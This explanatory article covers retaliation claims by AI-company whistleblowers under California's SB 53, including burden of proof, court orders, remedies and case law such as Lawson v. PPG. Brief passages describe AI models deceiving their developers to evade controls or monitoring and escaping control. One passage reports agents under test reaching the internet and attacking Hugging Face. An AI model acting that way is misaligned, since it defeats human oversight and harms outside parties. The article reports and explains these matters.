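# Suing over retaliation against AI whistleblowers in California: burden of proof, remedies and the Attorney General's role under SB 53

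## What SB 53 gives an AI employee who is punished for reporting a danger

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. One chapter, in the Business and Professions Code, requires AI developers to publish and report information about the dangers of their models. Another, in the Labor Code, protects certain employees who report those dangers or a developer's violation of the first chapter. An employee who loses a job over such a report would sue under the Labor Code chapter, and nearly all the rules for doing so are in section 1107.1.

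Insiders matter to SB 53 because the law relies heavily on what companies disclose about themselves. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that developers, who hold much of the technical expertise, devise their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, and public bodies then check the claims. An employee who works on model safety is well placed to know whether the published account is true. The Legislature's findings at the start of the signed act, reproduced in LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), list whistleblower protections among the "key instruments to increase transparency". New York and Illinois have since taken up similar frameworks.

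### Companies, employees and reports

The ban on retaliation binds every frontier developer, meaning a person or company that has trained, or begun training, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many different tasks. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and run an anonymous internal reporting channel, and only they face the act's civil penalties. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the research institute LawAI could identify only two covered companies from public information in January 2026, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI as large. That count is now old. Companies often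 keep their training totals private, so an employee who sues may have to use the employer's own records to prove that it crossed the computing threshold.

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code chapter recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to, tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) that results in death, injury or loss of property
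- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

Contractors fall outside the definition unless a court treats them as employees. Employees with other duties also fall outside it, but section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, still protects them when they report a suspected violation of law.

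A protected disclosure has to meet three conditions, each of which the employer can contest in court. First, the report must indicate either that the developer has violated the transparency chapter or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A report of such a danger can be protected even if nobody has broken a law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Second, the report must go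 to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem, so a post on social media does not qualify. Third, the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows what the report alleges, so an employee who turns out to be wrong can still be protected.

A covered employee at a large developer may use the internal channel on a good-faith belief alone, but a claim under section 1107.1 requires reasonable cause. LawAI notes that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose anonymity, be punished and still have no claim under that section.

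### The ban and the clauses that enforce it

Employment in California is "at will" by default, which means an employer may dismiss someone for any reason or none unless a law forbids that reason. A retaliation statute is one such law. Under section 1107.1(a), as printed by FindLaw, a frontier developer may not have a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, or that "retaliates against a covered employee for disclosing" one. Retaliation means punishing someone for making a report. Lawyers call the punishment an adverse action, and examples include dismissal and demotion. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California’s TFAIA* (2026), a guide for California lawyers, describes the protection as a bar on adverse action against a covered employee for protected activity.

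That sentence is clumsily drafted. Read strictly, it bans retaliation only by a rule, policy or contract, so an employer might argue that it doesn't cover firing one engineer. That argument looks weak because later clauses of the same section refer to a "prohibited action against the covered employee" and to "the claim of the retaliation", which would make little sense if the ban covered only written policies. The act also directs courts to construe it liberally.

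Section 1107.1 goes on, in subdivisions (f) to (j), to set the rules for enforcing the ban:

- (f) Attorney's fees: the court may order the developer to pay the reasonable legal fees of an employee who wins. Without such a clause, each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers.
- (g) Burden of proof: the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then show that it would have acted the same way without the report.
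- (h) Injunctive relief: the employee may ask the superior court, California's trial court, for an order while the case is still pending.
- (i) No stay pending appeal: the developer cannot suspend such an order by appealing against it.
- (j) Other claims and remedies: section 1102.5 continues to apply in full, and whatever an employee obtains under section 1107.1 comes on top of remedies under other California laws.

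### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof is the duty to persuade the judge or jury of a fact. If the evidence leaves the matter in doubt, the side with the burden loses on that point. A retaliation case is mostly a dispute about motive, and the employer holds most of the evidence of its motives, so which side carries the burden can decide the result.

Suppose a safety engineer tells the Attorney General that the company failed to report a critical safety incident. Three weeks later the company lays off forty people, including the engineer. The engineer first has to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the report was a contributing factor in the decision. Preponderance, the ordinary standard in civil cases, means more likely than not. A contributing factor is a reason that played some part, even if others did too. An email in which a manager complained about the report while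 drawing up the layoff list might be enough, even though the company also needed to cut costs.

The company can still win through what lawyers call the same-decision defense. It must prove by clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the fact is highly probable, that it would have laid off the engineer for legitimate, independent reasons even without the report. If a jury put the chance that the engineer would have lost the job anyway at 60 percent, the company would meet the ordinary standard of proof but most likely fail this stricter one. The figure is only an illustration, since judges explain the standards to juries in words and California law attaches no percentage to the higher one.

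The clause therefore deliberately favors the employee, who can get past the first stage with a modest amount of evidence. The employer must then show that its defense is much more likely to be true than not.

### Court orders and money

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, such as an order to give an employee the job back. A permanent injunction comes at the end of a case, but subdivision (h) also allows temporary or preliminary orders long before trial. To get one, the employee must show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, which is less than the proof needed to win the case. The court must also consider the "chilling effect", meaning whether the punishment will frighten other covered employees out of asserting their rights. Even with an order in place, the developer may still discipline or dismiss the employee for conduct unrelated to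 the claim.

Once an employee has won such an order, subdivision (i) keeps it in force while the developer appeals. Under California's general rule, an appeal can suspend the order. Without subdivision (i), a developer with a large legal budget could appeal at once and keep the employee out of work until the appeal ended.

Damages compensate the injured person for losses such as missed wages, while a civil penalty is a sum that a statute fixes or caps to punish and deter, regardless of the loss. Under section 1102.5, an employer that retaliates is liable for both damages and a civil penalty of $10,000, according to the law firm Seyfarth's guide *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). Section 1107.1 has no damages clause of its own, and commentators disagree about whether an employee can recover damages under it. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting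 Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) treats relief as limited to injunctions and attorney's fees, while LawAI expects damages to be available.

### Who can enforce which part

Under the signed text of SB 53, the Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, does not sue on behalf of punished employees. A summary of the bill by the California Legislature (2025) could easily give the opposite impression, because it mentions "whistleblower protections and enforcement by the Attorney General" in a single phrase.

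It is up to the employee to pursue a retaliation claim. An employee who sues chooses the lawyer, decides whether to settle, and keeps what the court awards. The employee can also complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who investigates retaliation without a lawsuit. Section 1107.1 refers to an "administrative proceeding" as well as a civil action. A complaint must normally reach the Labor Commissioner within one year of the retaliatory act, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*.

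Breaches of the transparency chapter are for the Attorney General alone. A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a document that the chapter requires
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about how it follows its own safety framework
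- fails to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, for which the usual deadline is 15 days from discovery
- fails to comply with its own framework

Only the Attorney General can sue to recover that penalty. An employee who discovers such a breach cannot sue for the penalty or collect a share of it, and retaliation is not one of the violations that trigger it. Smaller frontier developers owe some of the same duties, including incident reporting, but the penalty does not apply to them. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's briefing for employers, also distinguishes the Attorney General's sole authority over these penalties from the employee's own right to sue over adverse action.

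On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over a July incident in which AI agents the company was testing got onto the public internet and attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. The case is a recent example of state enforcement. The plaintiff is "the People of the State of California", and no individual victim or employee has to come forward as a party. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53's penalty clause. The penalties at stake are therefore smaller than under that clause, at $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

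In the complaint, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a company spokesperson said that OpenAI had been transparent, had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, and was being singled out over a problem that every major lab has found. If Bonta's account is right, an employee who reports what the subpoenas did not bring out could help the state a great deal, and the employer may be tempted to punish that employee. The Attorney General receives such reports and must publish an anonymized annual summary of them from 2027, but nothing in section 1107.1 requires the office to go to court for the person who made one.

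The SB 53 provisions that a punished AI employee would rely on come largely from older California law. The Legislature wrote the burden-of-proof rule, section 1102.6, in 2003 for employees in every industry. It added rules on temporary court orders in 2017 and on attorney's fees in 2020, then copied all three into SB 53 in 2025 with small changes. Judges have had years to interpret the original rules, most importantly in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes*, where the California Supreme Court confirmed in 2022 that section 1102.6 governs claims under section 1102.5. An AI employee's lawyer will look to decisions on the original rules for the meaning of the copied clauses.

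## The burden-of-proof rule, from its enactment in 2003 to the Lawson decision in 2022

California has protected whistleblowers in every industry since 1984, when the Legislature enacted section 1102.5. That statute banned retaliation but gave no rules for proving it, so judges borrowed a test from discrimination law. In 2003 the Legislature enacted a burden-of-proof rule, section 1102.6. Many courts overlooked it and kept using the borrowed test until January 2022, when Justice Kruger wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* that section 1102.6 governs section 1102.5 claims.

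### Why the Legislature acted in 2003

Section 1102.6 was a response to the corporate frauds of the early 2000s. The energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom had collapsed after hiding their true finances from investors. Senator Martha Escutia introduced Senate Bill 777 with the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, then named the Foundation for Taxpayer and Consumer Rights, which argued that insiders had known about the frauds long before the public did. Governor Gray Davis had vetoed a similar bill in 2002, but he signed this one in 2003. The committee papers that Kruger quotes give the aim as "earlier and more frequent reporting of wrongdoing" by employees and managers.

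Congress had already responded to the same scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud. Its whistleblower provisions grew out of a bill by Senator Patrick Leahy that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved unanimously, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Legislative History of Title VIII of HR 2673*. Sarbanes-Oxley takes its burden of proof from a 2000 statute on airline workers, which places a light burden on the employee and a heavy one on the employer. Congress had used that pairing as early as 1989, in a law for federal civil servants. Kruger describes the Sarbanes-Oxley scheme as nearly identical to section 1102.6 and mentions a similar one for nuclear workers. The opinion does not say that California copied either, though the dates and the wording make Sarbanes-Oxley the likely model.

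Section 1102.6 sets out both sides' burdens in one sentence. The employee must first show that retaliation contributed to the punishment, and loses if they cannot. If the employee succeeds, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the employee's, that it would have made the same decision anyway.

Lawmakers talked mostly about the employer's burden of proof. According to one bill analysis, existing law required only a preponderance of the evidence from the employer, and the memo to the governor presented the higher standard as an extension of the whistleblower law. When Davis signed the bill, Jamie Court of the sponsoring group said that it created "a very difficult burden of proof for employers", according to an account republished by Consumer Watchdog. Hardly anyone discussed the employee's burden, which later let employers argue that the old test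 had survived.

### The older test and the split in the courts

The borrowed test comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a race discrimination case that the US Supreme Court decided in 1973. Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, sued an aircraft maker that had refused to rehire him. The Court wanted a way to try such cases when the employee has no direct evidence of motive, such as an incriminating memo. California judges adapted its answer to whistleblowers:

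1. The employee makes an initial showing, which lawyers call a prima facie case. It consists of a protected report, a punishment after it, and some causal link between the two.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason for the punishment.
3. The employee proves that this reason is a pretext, meaning a cover story for retaliation.

At the second stage, the employer has only a burden of production, meaning it must offer evidence of a lawful reason but need not persuade anyone that the reason was the real one. The burden of persuasion stays with the employee throughout, whereas under section 1102.6 it shifts to the employer once the employee has proved a contributing factor.

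Three published decisions of the California Court of Appeal, in 2005, 2007 and 2014, applied the three-stage test to section 1102.5 claims without citing section 1102.6. This happened partly because judges rely on earlier cases. *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2020), an order from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, traces one such line of citations. The trial judge in Lawson's case relied on a 2013 federal ruling, which relied on the 2005 Court of Appeal decision, *Patten*. *Patten* relied on a case from 1992, eleven years before section 1102.6 existed.

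Other judges noticed the statute but disagreed about what it was for, so in 2020 an employee's chances could still depend on which judge heard the case. Some judges, including a California appellate panel that year, applied the statute in full. A few cited both section 1102.6 and the three-stage test in the same opinion. Some federal judges used the three-stage test to decide whether a case could go to trial and left section 1102.6 for the jury. Employers also argued that the statute covered only "mixed-motive" cases, in which the employer had both lawful and unlawful reasons, but the Ninth Circuit found no such limit in the text.

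### Wallen Lawson's case

PPG Architectural Finishes, a paint manufacturer, hired Wallen Lawson in June 2015 to look after its products in Lowe's home improvement stores in Southern California. The company judged its territory managers by monthly sales targets and by scores on "market walks", in which a superior toured the stores with them. On the first walk, in late 2016, Lawson received the top rating, "exceptional". Lawson's direct supervisor, Clarence Moore, conducted all the later ones. Lawson's scores fell to "marginal" and then twice to "unsuccessful", and Lawson missed the monthly sales target eight times in the year up to March 2017.

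In April 2017, by Lawson's account, Moore told the team to mis-tint slow-selling paint by mixing it to colors that no customer had ordered. A mis-tinted can counted as sold to Lowe's, which had to sell it off at a deep discount, and PPG avoided buying back unsold stock. Lawson reported the scheme anonymously through PPG's ethics portal on 21 April and told Moore by phone that there was "no way" of taking part. PPG put Lawson on a performance improvement plan that same month.

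A second anonymous report in June led to an investigation, and the company ordered the practice to stop. Moore remained Lawson's supervisor and kept scoring the market walks. Lawson got a "marginal" score in July, received a 30-day extension, and did worse in August. Moore and Moore's superior recommended dismissal, and PPG fired Lawson on 6 September 2017.

Lawson sued in federal court in 2018. PPG asked for summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case before trial because no reasonable jury could find for the other side. The judge applied *McDonnell Douglas* and granted PPG's request in 2019. On appeal, Lawson argued that the judge should have used section 1102.6. Federal courts have no authority to settle the meaning of a state statute, so the Ninth Circuit referred the question to the California Supreme Court, a procedure called certification. The appeals judges explained that the choice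 of test would decide the appeal, because it seemed "reasonably clear" to them that Lawson would get past summary judgment under the statute.

The California Supreme Court sided with Lawson, mainly because of the text of section 1102.6. PPG argued that the section merely wrote an employer's defense into law and raised the standard for proving it. Justice Kruger answered that it also sets out what the employee must prove and by what standard, making it "a complete set of instructions" for both sides. The 2003 Legislative Counsel's digest, the official summary printed with the bill, also supports this reading because it refers to the evidentiary burdens of "the parties".

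The second reason was that *McDonnell Douglas* is designed to find the single true reason for an employer's action, lawful or unlawful, while a contributing-factor rule allows for several. An employee can satisfy section 1102.6 while conceding that the employer's stated reason was genuine, provided that retaliation was also a reason. An employee who had to prove pretext would therefore have to prove more than the statute requires. Federal courts had mostly reached the same conclusion about Sarbanes-Oxley and similar laws.

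As a fallback, PPG proposed keeping the old test for summary judgment only. Kruger objected that an employee might then never reach a jury, because the judge would first require proof that retaliation was in effect the only factor. PPG also warned that too many meritless claims would go to trial. The court replied that employers can still raise the same-decision defense at summary judgment, and that a company unhappy with the employee's low initial burden should take its complaint to the Legislature.

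A 2003 Senate analysis cited *McDonnell Douglas* as existing law but described a different test, much closer to the rule for public employees who claim that the government punished their speech. The Ninth Circuit had read the analysis as a sign that lawmakers meant to replace *McDonnell Douglas*, while PPG read it as a sign that they meant to keep it. Kruger concluded that the legislative history gave no clear answer and relied on the text of the statute.

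### The same facts under each test

Lawson easily passes the first stage of *McDonnell Douglas* because he objected to the scheme and then lost his job. PPG passes the second by pointing to the failed improvement plan. Lawson must then show that poor performance was a pretext, which is very hard on this record because his scores and sales had dropped before the April complaint. A judge who thinks PPG did care about those numbers has to rule for the company, even if Moore's anger also contributed to the dismissal.

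Under section 1102.6, Lawson's poor record, which predates his complaint, does not defeat his case at the first step, where he needs to show only that Moore's anger was one of the reasons he was fired. The record matters at the second step, where PPG must use it to prove that it would have fired him anyway, and any serious doubt now counts against the company. The result changes because the burden on this weak point of the case moves from Lawson to PPG.

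The Ninth Circuit's *Wallen Lawson v. PPG Arch. Finishes, Inc* (2022) sent the case back to the trial court in February 2022. That November, a different trial judge, James Selna, granted PPG summary judgment again, this time under section 1102.6. He held that PPG had met the clear-and-convincing standard because Lawson's sales and scores were already poor before the first report, according to Bloomberg Law's *PPG Wins Retaliation Suit Despite Worker-Friendly Proof Standard* (2022).

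The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in July 2024 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*. The trial court had repeatedly faulted Lawson for not proving pretext, about ten months after the California Supreme Court had said that employees don't need to. The Ninth Circuit also held that PPG had to show that it *would* have fired Lawson over the numbers, not just that it *could* have.

After an April 2025 trial, a jury found for Lawson on 1 May, awarding $20,000 in lost pay and $2 million for emotional harm. He had lost twice on the written record, and the jury's decision came almost eight years after PPG dismissed him. The Central District of California's *Tentative Order Regarding Defendant's Motion for Judgement as a Matter of Law* then rejected PPG's attempt to overturn the verdict. The 2024 appeals ruling is unpublished and binds no other court, but it and the tentative order examine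 the evidence in more detail than the Supreme Court needed to.

### Proving that a report contributed

The contributing-factor standard is a low bar. Kruger adopts a definition from a federal railroad case, under which a contributing factor is any factor that, alone or with others, "tends to affect in any way the outcome of the decision". California's discrimination statute sets a higher bar, requiring that the unlawful reason was a "substantial" factor. Employers rarely admit their motive directly, so employees mostly rely on circumstantial evidence.

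Lawson's best evidence was the timing of the improvement plan. Phone records showed a call with Moore on 25 April 2017, and Moore emailed human resources to request the plan the next day. PPG claimed that Moore had raised the plan two weeks earlier, but the emails could also refer to a discussion of Lawson's performance alone. The Ninth Circuit stressed that the plan put Lawson on the path to dismissal, so a jury could link the firing in September to the conversation in April. The most important decision in a retaliation case may therefore come before the dismissal.

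Timing is weaker evidence under the older test. In *Kama v. Mayorkas* (2024), a federal discrimination case, the Ninth Circuit held that a 56-day gap between a complaint and a firing did not show pretext, according to *A Review of Recent Employment Law Cases*, a summary by the law firm Helmer Friedman LLP.

A manager can hardly punish someone for a report the manager doesn't know about. PPG argued that no superior knew who had sent the anonymous complaints, and the trial court did not base its decision on them. The case depended on the phone call, and Moore denied the substance of Lawson's account of it. PPG argued that the three-minute call was too short for Lawson to have said what he remembered saying. The court left that question to the jury, which was entitled to believe Lawson. Lawson's lawyers also suggested that Moore had "put together" who was behind the complaints.

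An AI employee who uses the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires of large developers faces the same difficulty. Anonymity protects the employee while it lasts, but once it fails, the employee has to prove that somebody worked out who made the report. A dated message to a manager, or a note of a conversation, is much easier to present to a jury.

A change in evaluations is suspect when the person who felt accused does the grading. A different manager had given Lawson the highest score in the country less than a year before the dismissal. On the August market walk, Moore awarded zero points 17 times, although Lawson showed that PPG's policy allowed partial credit, and Lawson had missed the pass mark by only four points. PPG replied that Moore had given Lawson low scores from the start, in December 2016, months before any complaint. This was the company's strongest argument, and it probably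 explains why two trial judges ruled for PPG. The Ninth Circuit answered that low scores before a complaint do not prove that the later ones were accurate, since Lawson might have improved and Moore might have refused to record the improvement.

PPG's policy required weekly coaching during an improvement plan, but Moore did not provide it. Lawson complained to human resources, which extended the plan by 30 days as a corrective measure, and Moore still skipped the meetings. A jury could conclude that Moore wanted the plan to fail. The company also changed its description of the misconduct. In emails, Moore called some errors in a training log "inaccuracies", but at the dismissal meeting the company called them "falsifying". The human resources officer later testified that there was no actual evidence of intent.

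Two further kinds of evidence helped Lawson. Moore was a poor witness, having denied asking for Lawson's dismissal despite requesting it in an email of 21 August 2017. In its *Tentative Minute Order re Motions in Limine* (2025), a set of pretrial rulings on what the jury could hear, the Central District of California also allowed evidence of how PPG had treated Moore, whom it had promoted. The court thought that firing the person who reported a fraud while rewarding the person who devised it could support a finding of hostility.

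None of this evidence is specific to the paint industry, and a research manager's review of a safety engineer involves at least as much discretion as a score sheet for store displays.

### Retaliatory intent and *Murray v. UBS*

Causation and intent are separate questions, because a report can lead to a dismissal even though nobody wished to punish the employee for it. Kruger agreed with PPG that liability under section 1102.6 "does require proof of retaliatory intent", and disagreed only that *McDonnell Douglas* is the right way to prove it.

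Two years later the US Supreme Court took the opposite view on Sarbanes-Oxley, the statute that section 1102.6 closely resembles. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, was fired after complaining that traders were pressing for slanted reports. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court set the verdict aside because the trial judge had not told the jury to look for retaliatory intent. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. An employee must show that whistleblowing was a contributing factor in the employer's decision, but need not also show hostility. The justices reasoned that Congress chose the two-step burden of proof as the way to determine the employer's motive. An employer that moves a whistleblower out of a job because it believes the person would be happier elsewhere is still treating that employee worse because of the whistleblowing.

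Suppose an AI company takes an engineer off a project after the engineer reports to the Attorney General, because its lawyers want to keep a potential witness away from the evidence. No one holds a grudge against the engineer. Under *Murray*, the engineer has proved the first step. In California, the company would quote Kruger's sentence and say it did not want to punish anyone.

The engineer has decent answers. *Murray* does not bind California courts on the meaning of a California statute, but Kruger relied on Sarbanes-Oxley decisions when rejecting *McDonnell Douglas*. In the remark about intent, the court accepted a premise raised by the party it ruled against, so a later court could treat the remark as unnecessary to the result. Elsewhere in the opinion, Kruger wrote only that "whistleblowing was a contributing factor", with no mention of motive. The difference will matter in few cases,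 because an employee who proves that a report was one of the reasons for a dismissal has usually proved intent in the ordinary sense. The point is still open, though, and a developer's lawyers will probably press it.

In February 2025 the appeals court set aside the verdict in Murray's case a second time, because the trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The court thought this allowed liability for the kind of report that might influence a firing, whether or not it did. Kruger's opinion quotes almost the same words, so a careful lawyer for an employee would aim to prove that the report did influence the decision.

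### The 90-day presumption

Senate Bill 497, in effect since 1 January 2024, created a rebuttable presumption in the employee's favor when an employer takes a prohibited action within 90 days of the protected activity. The court must accept the presumption unless the employer produces evidence against it. The Legislature added it to only two sections of the Labor Code: section 98.6, which mainly protects employees who assert their rights under that code, and section 1197.5, on equal pay. Although people often describe the bill as covering whistleblowers generally, it changed only the clause on civil penalties in section 1102.5, so an employee who sues under that section alone cannot rely on the presumption.

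Section 98.6 also forbids punishing an employee for conduct described in the Labor Code chapter that begins at section 1101 and includes section 1102.5. An employee who reports a violation of law can therefore invoke the presumption indirectly, by adding a claim under section 98.6. The employer would reply that the presumption applies to actions prohibited by "this section" and does not carry over to the section 1102.5 claim in the same lawsuit. The statute's wording seems to support the employer.

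Section 98.6 is even harder to apply to section 1107.1. It refers to Chapter 5, but the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) places the new whistleblower provisions in a separate Chapter 5.1, which begins at section 1107. SB 53 makes its remedies cumulative with those of other laws, but this does not extend the other laws. A covered employee who reports that a developer broke the law can still use the indirect route through section 1102.5, which also protects that report. An employee who reports a catastrophic danger that involves no breach of law cannot, and will have to argue from the timing of events, as Lawson did.

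The presumption would have helped Lawson little in any case. His dismissal came 83 days after the second anonymous report but 134 days after the phone call, which was the complaint he could prove Moore had heard.

### Section 1107.1(g) beside section 1102.6

LawAI describes the rule in SB 53 as a reversal of the burden of proof, which is accurate from the second step onward, since the employee still has to prove the first. A comparison with the text on FindLaw shows that the drafters reused the 2003 sentence with five phrases changed.

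| Section 1102.6 | Section 1107.1(g) | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "In a civil action or administrative proceeding" | "In a civil action" | The new rule does not mention cases before the Labor Commissioner |
| "an activity proscribed by Section 1102.5" | "an activity proscribed by this section" | The reference now takes in everything that section 1107.1 forbids |
| "against the employee" | "against the covered employee" | Only employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents benefit |
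| "the employer shall have the burden" | "the frontier developer shall have the burden" | The employee must establish that the defendant is a frontier developer |
| "activities protected by Section 1102.5" | "activities protected by this section" | Reports of catastrophic danger count even without a breach of law |

The rest is identical, including both standards of proof, the contributing-factor test and the phrase "legitimate, independent reasons". Because the drafters kept the words that *Lawson* had interpreted three years earlier, an employee has a strong argument that the old three-stage test does not apply to section 1107.1 cases either.

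The missing reference to administrative proceedings is hard to explain. The next subdivision, on court orders, mentions an "administrative proceeding brought pursuant to this section", so the drafters evidently expected such cases. A developer could argue that the heavier burden does not apply to a section 1107.1 claim before the Labor Commissioner. The employee could answer that a copying error should not weaken protection for the same report in a cheaper forum. An employee whose report also falls under section 1102.5 can avoid the dispute, because section 1102.6 covers both civil and administrative proceedings.

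The rule requires the employee to show that "activity proscribed by this section" was a contributing factor in the alleged retaliation. One would expect it to refer to the employee's report, but the section protects that report. "Proscribed" means forbidden, and the forbidden activity is the employer's retaliation. Read literally, the employee must show that retaliation contributed to retaliation, which is circular. The flaw dates from 2003, and SB 53 reproduced it.

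*Lawson* does not discuss whether the employee must prove motive separately from cause, and it words the employee's burden in two ways. One passage requires the employee to show that "whistleblowing was a contributing factor" in the decision, which concerns only cause and fits well with *Murray*. The formal answer to the Ninth Circuit refers instead to "retaliation for an employee's protected activities", which leaves room for a separate inquiry into motive and is the wording a developer would prefer. California's standard jury instruction for section 1102.5 claims follows the first wording, so the jury decides whether the employee's disclosure was a contributing factor in the employer's decision.

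The literal words could also have a use of their own in section 1107.1, because the section bans not only retaliatory firing but also contracts and policies that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures. If a developer enforced an unlawful confidentiality clause and dismissed an engineer for breaching it, enforcing the clause would be the forbidden activity, and it would have contributed to the dismissal in the ordinary sense. The engineer would satisfy the first step on either reading, and the clause itself would be the evidence.

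## Court orders during the case, from the 2017 law to SB 53

Senate Bill 306, which Governor Jerry Brown signed on 3 October 2017, lets an employee ask a judge for reinstatement near the start of a case. It took effect on 1 January 2018, too late to help Wallen Lawson, whom PPG had dismissed less than four weeks before Brown signed it. SB 53 repeats the main clauses of SB 306.

### The ordinary test for a preliminary injunction

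A plaintiff who cannot wait for the hearing on a preliminary injunction can ask for a temporary restraining order in the meantime. In an ordinary California case, the judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial and how much each side would suffer before then. Judge Salvatore Sirna (2023), in *Tentative Ruling*, explained that a strong showing on one point can make up for a weaker showing on the other. The plaintiff has the burden of showing at least a reasonable probability of winning.

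A business protecting its property can meet this test. For example, Judge Noël Wise granted Sky Partners an injunction because the company's evidence showed a reasonable probability of success on claims that included misappropriation.

Dismissed workers have more trouble getting a court order during the case. They have to show that they will probably win, often before they have seen the employer's emails or questioned its managers under oath. They also have to show harm that money cannot repair. California courts generally refuse a preliminary injunction when damages at the end of the case would fully compensate the plaintiff, and lost pay is easy to calculate.

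The California Labor Commissioner's Office's *2018 Retaliation Complaint Report* describes a worker whose employer fired him a few days after the office sent notice of his overtime claim. He found no work for three years, sold his home, and moved his family to Nebraska for a job at an egg processing plant. After a trial, the court awarded $279,220. Under the ordinary test, a judge could have treated the possibility of a later award as a reason to refuse an order at the start of the case.

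### SB 306 and its lower threshold

Senator Robert Hertzberg introduced SB 306 in February 2017 as a set of technical corrections to the Labor Code. The April text, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB306* (2017), replaced them with new enforcement powers. Under the law at the time, the Labor Commissioner could ask a court for an order only after investigating a complaint and finding a violation. The statute gave the office 60 days to do that, but according to the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), investigations could take as long as three years.

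Under SB 306, the Labor Commissioner can go to court during an investigation after finding reasonable cause to believe that a person has broken a law within the office's jurisdiction. This power is in section 98.7 of the Labor Code, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024).

Employees with a pending section 1102.5 case also gained the right to petition the superior court directly, under section 1102.61 (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1102.61*). The threshold in section 1102.62 is again reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. Goodwin's *California Retaliation Law Altered to Favor Employees*, a law firm's note for employers, pointed out that the employee no longer had to prove irreparable harm.

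CalChamber opposed the bill. It argued that a worker alleging retaliation would be in a better position than a victim of stalking, who must show irreparable harm and probable success to get a restraining order. It also asked what an employer could do if an employee with a court order then harassed or threatened colleagues, since nothing in the bill allowed dismissal for good cause.

Lawmakers responded to the objection about misconduct by adding an exception that the April text lacked, but they kept the low threshold. Under the signed law, an order does not stop an employer from disciplining or dismissing someone for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim. The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 29 and the Senate by 25 to 14, according to LegiScan's *CA SB306* (2017).

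### Known uses since 2018

The California Labor Commissioner's Office listed the injunction power among the tools it was about to gain in January 2018. Its annual retaliation reports for 2018 to 2021 do not mention any petition made during an investigation, although they describe other court work in some detail. The *2019 Retaliation Complaint Report* records court orders and settlements that required employers to post notices, train staff, clean up personnel files and provide references, but does not link any of them to an open investigation.

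The office has won reinstatement in other ways. In 2020 a McDonald's franchisee in Los Angeles fired four workers who had reported unsafe conditions during the pandemic. According to the California Labor Commissioner's *2020 Retaliation Complaint Report*, the office issued citations in February 2021 ordering the franchisee to take them back. The office issues citations itself, and an employer that disagrees has to contest them.

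In the quickest reinstatement in the reports, an employer fired a worker who had called in sick with symptoms from a COVID-19 vaccine, and the worker called the California Labor Commissioner's Office the next day. An official phoned the employer to explain the sick-leave rules, and the employer offered the job back. The office's *2021 Retaliation Complaint Report* gives this as an example of its early engagement program, which began in December 2020.

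Workload probably explains part of the record. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New California Law Raises the Stakes in Labor Commissioner Investigations* (2017) predicted that the office's limited resources might lessen the law's impact. Unassigned or backlogged cases then rose from 732 in 2019 to 3,378 in 2021. The office may have used the power since, but no newer figures are public. The list of reports in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Bureau of Field Enforcement Report*, revised in June 2026, includes no retaliation report after 2021's.

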